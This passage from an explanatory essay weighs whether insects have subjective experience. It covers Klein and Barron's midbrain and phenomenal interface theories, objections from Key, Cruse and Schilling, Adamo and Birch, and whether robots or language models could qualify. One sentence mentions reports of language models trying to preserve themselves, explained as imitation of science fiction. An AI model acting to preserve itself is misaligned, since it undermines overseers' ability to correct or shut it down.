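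Merker also suggested looking for insect behaviour that resembles an absence seizure. He thought that if an awake insect sometimes lost its flexible, spontaneous behaviour but kept its automatic behaviour, this would be about as close to demonstrating sentience as outside observation can get. This evidence would have the same weakness as the seizure evidence from children with hydranencephaly, because the control the insect lost might not have been conscious.

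### Does the fly brain monitor itself?

Key and colleagues argue that the fly's wiring rules out experience, at least of pain, because it lacks the hierarchy of internal models that they require. The hierarchy has three levels:

1. A sensory pathway detects and recognises the stimulus and produces a response.
2. A forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of the input and predicts the response. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the actual response, and the model uses the error to improve.
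3. A second forward model predicts the output of the first, using information from the rest of the brain, and broadcasts the result widely.

They argue that one forward model is not enough, because the cerebellum uses such models to control movement and is not needed for awareness. They regard even the full hierarchy as a minimum, and think subjective experience requires further processing.

Key and colleagues then looked for this arrangement in the pathways that carry harmful stimuli in *Drosophila*. The larval nerve cord has no circuit that monitors the escape pathway from outside. In the mushroom bodies, dopamine neurons compare expected with actual harm, but they sit inside the learning circuit and mix signals about harm with signals about odour. In the adult brain, several regions process harmful stimuli in parallel, but none receives a full copy of another region's output, which a comparator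 would need. Key and colleagues conclude that flies, and insects with similar brains, do not feel pain, but call this conclusion defeasible.

In 2016, Klein and Barron answered Key's demand for "observer" networks by citing feedback circuits, but these circuits do not amount to two layers of forward models. Key had also proposed in 2016 that experience involves high-level representations entering working memory. The heading signal that persists in darkness is a simple form of short-term memory, though Key probably would not count it as high-level.

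The efference-copy recordings are a better reply. Neurons in the fly's visual system receive what appears to be a prediction of how they would respond to a turn, which is much of what the first forward model is supposed to provide. The survey by Key and colleagues concerned harmful stimuli, so a failure to find forward models there does not show that flies lack them in vision. But nobody has shown that flies have the second layer.

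The requirement is also open to dispute. Key and colleagues derive it from the human cortex, where damage to the relevant circuits disrupts pain, but other animals may not need the same circuits. They also set aside neuromodulators, chemicals that change the state of whole circuits, as too slow for the rapid experience of pain. Insects rely heavily on neuromodulators to signal hunger, arousal and reward, so this excludes much of the evidence that Klein and Barron consider important. The wiring argument is a serious challenge for those who accept the two-layer requirement, but it gives others little reason to rule out experience in flies.

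### Phenomenal interface theory

In 2025 Klein and Barron acknowledged that their earlier work had relied on a "loose generalization" of Merker's claims. Phenomenal interface theory replaces the part-by-part comparison of insect and vertebrate brains with a description of the problem they think both solve.

Klein and Barron use the example of a foraging bee, which has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. The value of each option depends on the bee's own hunger and the colony's needs, and the reward may come only after a long series of actions. They divide the task into three parts: estimating what each action is worth, choosing an action, and learning from the result. The phenomenal interface handles the estimating. It puts information from the senses, the body and memory into a common framework and produces a list of possible actions,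 each with a vector of expected values.

Klein and Barron assign this work in insects to the central complex and mushroom bodies together. The central complex corrects for the insect's own movements and keeps track of its heading. Klein and Barron follow the mathematician Henri Poincaré in arguing that consistent correction for one's own movements is enough to define a space with an origin. This gives the animal a representation of the world "from here" without an explicit representation of itself. The mushroom bodies add learned value, which depends on the animal's current state. For instance, food-related stimuli attract a fly only when it is short of food.

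The connectomes give some support for treating the two structures as connected. Kopel simulated signals that moved at random from neuron to neuron, favouring connections with more synapses. In the third of three flies, after allowing for chance, signals from the mushroom bodies were about 12 times as likely to reach the central complex as signals from the antennal lobes, where the fly's brain first processes smell.

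But the two structures did not look like one self-contained system. Signals in the heading circuit tended to spread through it before leaving, while signals in the mushroom bodies left before they could spread. The result for the heading circuit held only narrowly in the third fly and disappeared in a simple model that distinguished excitatory from inhibitory connections. Kopel also states that passing these tests is not evidence of experience.

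Klein and Barron let the common framework take whatever form best solves the problem, whereas Merker requires a simple map of the animal in its world. Their theory can therefore accommodate the world-centred signals found in 2022, but it is also harder to test, because a finding could count against Merker's version without counting against theirs.

The theory is more definite about the output. Klein and Barron deny that the brain simply adds up the values of each action, with a fixed weight for each need, to get a single score. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a bee can make one of three trips, with these expected values:

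| Trip | Value for nectar | Value for pollen | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pollen | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Mixed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If nectar has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and pollen has a weight of 1 − *w*, the nectar trip scores 1 + 8*w*, the pollen trip scores 9 − 8*w*, and the mixed trip always scores 4.5. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and no choice of weights selects the mixed trip. A bee that instead picks the trip whose smaller value is largest will choose the mixed trip, because its smaller value is 4.5 and that of each other trip is 1. To use this rule, the bee's brain has to keep the two values separate until it chooses.

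The advantage depends on each trip having to serve both needs. A bee that alternated between nectar and pollen trips would average 5 of each per trip, which is more of both than a mixed trip provides.

Phenomenal interface theory covers how the vectors are estimated, but not which rule a bee uses to choose between actions. The final choice happens downstream and may rely on rules of thumb, such as continuing the current action unless there is a strong reason to switch. The experiments that Klein and Barron cite do not show that insects compute such vectors. Hunger changes how flies respond to food, but a single score that rises with hunger would explain this equally well. Stronger evidence would come from recordings in which separate neural signals represented the value of the same action for different needs.

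## How the argument is applied to other animals and to machines

Barron and Klein argued that a certain kind of processing is enough for subjective experience. To conclude that some animals and machines lack experience, they also need to show that nothing can have experience without this processing. Klein and Barron made that further claim in 2016, writing that an organism cannot be conscious without the right kind of centralised integration and modelling. The evidence from vertebrates does little to support it. If a child with hydranencephaly is conscious without a working cortex, then a cortex is unnecessary, but some very different system might also produce experience. Barron and Klein could therefore be right about insects even if their argument for excluding jellyfish fails.

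### The lower limit

Klein and Barron placed many animals, all plants and, as far as they knew, every existing artefact below a cutoff for subjective experience. They rejected the broader views that lead some people to attribute experience to insects, which extend it to plants, to any reasonably complex system or even to all matter.

Box jellyfish do not meet the argument's standard for subjective experience, although they actively hunt prey using lensed eyes and chemical sensors. No part of their nervous system brings all this information together. Each sense organ separately adjusts the nearby nerve net and muscle, and these local adjustments steer the animal. Klein and Barron conclude that a jellyfish has no single perspective on its surroundings.

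The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a harder case because its nervous system is centralised. It has only 302 neurons, but it senses temperature, touch, chemicals, harmful stimuli and its own physiological state, and it combines these signals in a set of neurons that drive its movements. It can also learn and remember. In 2016, Klein and Barron excluded it because it has no spatial senses. It cannot detect where objects are in relation to one another, so it can connect two signals only when they occur together. A hungry worm moves around more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before, even if none is there now. This suggests that the insect's brain relates a need to a remembered place.

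Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling, who work on insect movement and robot control at Bielefeld University, questioned this contrast in *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016). They agreed that worms cannot navigate as bees and ants do, but argued that fairly simple, decentralised circuits could explain insect navigation. An insect could store the direction and distance to a food source, and separately remember which way to move when it sees a familiar view. They saw no evidence that insects represent spatial relationships between arbitrary objects. Later recordings from flies make a wholly decentralised account less plausible, because the central complex compares the fly's heading with a goal in the same coordinates. But the recordings do not show that flies represent spatial relationships between arbitrary objects, so that part of the objection still stands.

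In *Studying the whole of consciousness* (2025), Klein and Barron give a different reason for excluding the worm. They argue that its drives run largely in parallel and inhibit one another, so it never has to put them into a common framework for valuing actions. In their account, what the worm pursues is mostly a linear function of what it lacks, and its strongest motivation determines what it does.

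This version no longer depends on insects having anything like a map, but it relies on the unproven claim that a bee's brain keeps a separate value for each action. If the brain uses a single score instead, the 2025 reason for excluding worms would count against bees too, although bees would still have far better spatial abilities than worms.

Klein and Barron also exclude earthworms, bacteria, slime moulds and fungi. They include all the main vertebrate groups, and think insects, spiders and crustaceans are probably conscious of something. They call octopuses and squid "likely contenders", but want to know more about their nervous systems first. People who judge by behaviour often rank octopuses first among invertebrates. Klein and Barron are more cautious because they give more weight to how an animal does something than to what it does.

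### Would some robots already qualify?

Shelley Adamo, a biologist at Dalhousie University who studies insect behaviour, raised the best-known objection about machines. In *Subjective experience in insects* (2016), Adamo called Klein and Barron's definition of subjective experience unusually liberal and pointed out that someone could use it to argue that some modern robots have experiences. In a separate letter, Adamo objected that if autonomous robots already met the standard, Barron and Klein had redefined consciousness rather than explained it.

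This objection is more concrete than the zombie objection, which relies only on an imaginary creature. If engineers have already built machines that meet the standard, anyone who accepts the standard must either attribute experience to those machines or explain what they lack.

Cruse and Schilling gave the example of reaCog, a network they had developed to control a six-legged robot. Its design borrows from how insects control movement but does not copy the layout of an insect or mammal brain. It selects actions, makes decisions, navigates and learns. Its elements compete with one another, and no separate controller oversees them. It can also use an internal model of the robot's whole body to plan ahead and invent new solutions. Cruse and Schilling argued that reaCog should have subjective experience by Barron and Klein's standard.

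Cruse and Schilling compared reaCog with properties that people often attribute to consciousness. They found some basis for saying that it had access consciousness, meaning that information is available throughout the system to guide what it does. They found no basis for attributing subjective experience to it, because nobody knows which neural activity produces experience. They thought this gap in knowledge also undermined Barron and Klein's inference about insects.

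Cruse and Schilling supported this with an experiment on people. Participants learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared, one on each side of that position. The experimenters then flashed the single square for about 30 milliseconds and followed it with a longer display of the two squares. The participants reported seeing only the two squares, yet they pressed the button. Cruse and Schilling concluded that a function can operate in humans without experience, so finding a similar function in insects does not show that insects have experiences.

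As with blindsight, the participants were conscious throughout, so the experiment concerns the contents of experience rather than the capacity for it. A trained button press also involves much less than weighing several needs and possible actions together. The robot is therefore a more serious problem for Klein and Barron than the experiment with the squares is.

In a 2016 reply to their critics, Klein and Barron insisted that the relevant functions must be closely tied to specific biological problems and to how evolution solved them, starting with the problems that arose when organisms began to move under their own control. This would exclude reaCog if a system needed the right evolutionary history to have experiences, but they gave no argument that it does. A walking robot also faces some of the same problems as a walking insect, even though people designed it.

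Having needs may not be a better test of whether a system is conscious. Merker's selection triangle does include motivation, and Cruse and Schilling mention nothing like hunger or thirst in their description of reaCog. But an engineer could add a battery gauge that made the robot look for a charger when its power ran low, and few people would think the gauge had made the robot conscious.

Adamo had also asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron answered that pain is more useful to an animal than a withdrawal reflex because it lets the animal weigh an injury against its other needs. They cited a commentary by the biologist Robert Elwood, who pointed out that crabs and their relatives make such trade-offs. Their answer explains why weighing injuries is useful, but a robot could also weigh damage against battery charge. It doesn't explain why the weighing has to feel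 like anything, which was the point of Adamo's question.

Klein and Barron wrote in a published reply to Adamo and others that the general problem of explaining experience is hard because nobody yet knows what a satisfying answer would look like. This does not explain why an insect meets the standard and a robot doesn't.

Adamo also objected that, because an insect's brain is so small, any extra neurons needed for subjective experience would be a proportionately greater burden for an insect than for a mammal, which could weaken selection for the trait. The objection applies only if experience needs neurons beyond those that already control behaviour. Klein and Barron identify experience with the integrating process itself, so on their view it needs no extra neurons. Someone who rejects that identification has no reason to accept this answer, so the objection largely repeats the disagreement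 about whether the process is sufficient for experience.

### The 2025 answer

Klein and Barron answer the robot objection more directly with phenomenal interface theory. They now say that a system's abilities do not settle whether it is conscious, because what matters is how it solves the problem of valuing actions. They call this position "realizer functionalism". The theory describes the role of the phenomenal interface, but its claim about consciousness is about the process that fills this role in biological systems. They label that process π and describe it as a "transformation function" that is "as yet unknown".

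Klein and Barron use this distinction to exclude room-cleaning robots. Such a robot moves, locates itself and maps its surroundings, so an abstract description of it can sound like a description of a bee. But they doubt that the robot does these things in a way that resembles π.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, is a closer comparison. The network often does this by estimating the value of each possible action. Klein and Barron took their account of action values from this field, which they say explains the resemblance. They still doubt that existing systems qualify, because most are feedforward, meaning that signals pass from input to output without looping back, and because they seem to need far more computation than the recurrent circuits of a brain.

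Neither reason does much to settle the question. It is unclear why wasting computation should prevent a system from having experiences. Recurrence may matter more, but engineers can add it, and some reinforcement learning systems already have it. A recurrent system that controlled a body, corrected for its own movement and kept separate values for several needs would be much harder to judge than a vacuum cleaner, and nobody could say whether it qualified without knowing more about π.

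In their prize essay of the same year, Klein and Barron apply similar reasoning to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They doubt that these models are conscious because they regard them as completely feedforward and because the models have no wants or needs to balance against one another. A language model's job, they say, is to answer questions, which has nothing to do with maintaining a body. They explain stories of models trying to preserve themselves by saying that the models are imitating science fiction in their training data.

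The first reason needs a qualification. A language model computes each small piece of text in a single forward pass, but it then takes that text as input for the next piece, so its output feeds back into its computation. Klein and Barron could reply that this is very different from the dense recurrent connections in a brain. The description of the job is also too narrow for current systems, since developers use language models to run agents that pursue a task over many steps and choose between actions. The point about needs holds up better. An agent may balance several goals, but they usually come from its instructions, and it does not have to eat, rest or avoid injury to keep going.

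Klein and Barron think consciousness need not be limited to living things, and in the essay they say that a computer chip could in theory carry out the necessary computations. Their main reason is that animals could hardly have evolved as they did if every new eye, limb or food source had required a differently organised control system. They infer that the phenomenal interface learns to work with whatever body and senses it is connected to. Insects and humans also have different neurotransmitters and very different anatomy, so if both have an interface, it cannot be correctly described as a list of biological parts. They even suggest that trying to build conscious machines is probably the best way to understand consciousness.

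This partly answers Adamo. A robot no longer qualifies as conscious just because it can navigate, learn and choose between goals, and Klein and Barron don't have to claim that machines could never be conscious. But nobody can yet apply their new standard, which replaces one that some robots might meet.

The difficulty is choosing how abstractly to describe π. Klein and Barron accept that the description must be abstract enough to cover people who are blind, and they think such a description would almost certainly cover other mammals. They also claim that it covers the insect central complex, despite its very different circuitry. Extending the description to more kinds of brain means leaving out more biological detail, and a description loose enough to include a fly may also include some machines. They leave finding the right level of abstraction to future research, but are already confident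 that it would include flies and exclude robots.

Barron and Klein might say that the fly has more in common with vertebrates than the robot does. Its circuits are recurrent, and they evolved to control an animal with a body to maintain, which gives some reason to expect a solution similar to the vertebrate one. But evolution can also solve the same problem in different ways, as the fly's world-centred coordinates suggest. The evidence that insects have π is also still mostly about what their brains accomplish, and Barron and Klein treat that kind of evidence as insufficient for robots.

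Barron and Klein defend working with an unknown process by comparing themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan. Morgan, a geneticist, used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, without knowing how chromosomes carry hereditary information. The comparison is a fair defence of the research programme, because a theory can identify the right structures before anyone understands exactly how they work. It helps less with new cases, because Morgan's results applied to organisms with chromosomes, and no one could have used them to determine whether an entirely different material could carry heredity.

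### Weighing the argument with other evidence

People who have to judge many species at once have tended to treat the midbrain argument as one piece of evidence among several. The research organisation Rethink Priorities cited Barron and Klein in its 2019 review of invertebrate sentience and included "vertebrate midbrain-like function" in a long list of features. Used this way, the comparison can raise the probability that someone assigns to insect consciousness, even if they think Merker is probably wrong. Someone who also gives separate credit for navigation, learning and trade-offs between needs may be double counting, because these brain structures produce that behaviour.

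*Invertebrate sentience*, a review of the neuroscience by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, cites Klein and Barron on a narrower point. It argues that new pathways and brain regions are much more likely than additional neurons to produce qualitative changes in behaviour. It concludes that if behaviour and cognition are useful signs of sentience, a low neuron count is poor evidence against sentience. This supports Klein and Barron against one common objection, and a reader can accept it without accepting the midbrain theory.

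Such reviews have a practical purpose, because many people think that an animal's capacity for experience determines whether it deserves moral consideration. In their reply to the 2016 commentaries, Klein and Barron accepted that conscious insects would have moral standing, but said that how much people owe them depends on what they experience. Their original argument concerns only the capacity for experience, so it cannot establish how much an insect's life matters compared with a dog's. They consider it obvious that insects feel pain in a basic sense, because they class pain with hunger and thirst as a sensation that helps an animal look after its body. This is a separate claim, and someone could accept that insects have experiences while doubting that they feel pain. Klein and Barron also suggested that people may have duties to invertebrates as a group, such as a duty not to drive honey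 bees extinct with pesticides, even if it is hard to feel much sympathy for an individual bee.

Behavioural evidence has influenced recent public statements more than brain comparisons have. In 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Klein and Barron note that the declaration relied heavily on behavioural markers, which are things an animal does that may indicate experience.

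A study of honey bees by Barron and Clint Perry illustrates the limits of such markers. The bees received a reward for choosing correctly between two visual stimuli and bitter quinine for choosing wrongly, but they could also leave a trial without choosing. Leaving improved their overall performance, especially when the task was difficult. Researchers have taken similar results in vertebrates as evidence that animals know when they are uncertain. But Klein and Barron point out that a bee could do the same without representing its uncertainty, if it leaves whenever the two options look equally attractive. They conclude that no behavioural test will be enough on its own, and that researchers also need to find out how the brain produces the behaviour.

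Birch criticises both approaches. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* calls an approach "theory-heavy" if it takes a theory of consciousness based mainly on humans and applies it to other animals. Birch objects that even with a well-supported theory of human consciousness, we would not know how far a brain can differ from a human one before experience disappears. Barron and Klein's argument is open to this criticism, since Merker's best evidence comes from people and other mammals, and the insect brain resembles theirs in only some respects. Birch also rejects "theory-neutral" lists of markers, because without some theory it is hard to say why a behaviour should count as evidence of experience.

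Klein and Barron responded in 2025. They accept that there is no consensus theory of consciousness, and that a theory-neutral approach is appropriate for judging whether a group of animals is conscious. But they argue that this approach doesn't explain how insects could be conscious or why they would have become so. This is a good reason to keep developing theories, but it doesn't answer the criticism of theory-heavy inference, because deciding how abstractly to describe π raises the same problem as deciding how similar a brain must be.

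Birch proposes a "theory-light" alternative, which assumes only that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a group of cognitive abilities easier to use. Researchers would first identify abilities that are weaker or absent in people when they don't consciously see a stimulus. They would then look for the same abilities in an animal such as a bee, and test whether brief, masked stimuli like the flashed square make them disappear together. If they did, that would be evidence that bees have both conscious and unconscious perception, whether or not Merker is right about the midbrain.
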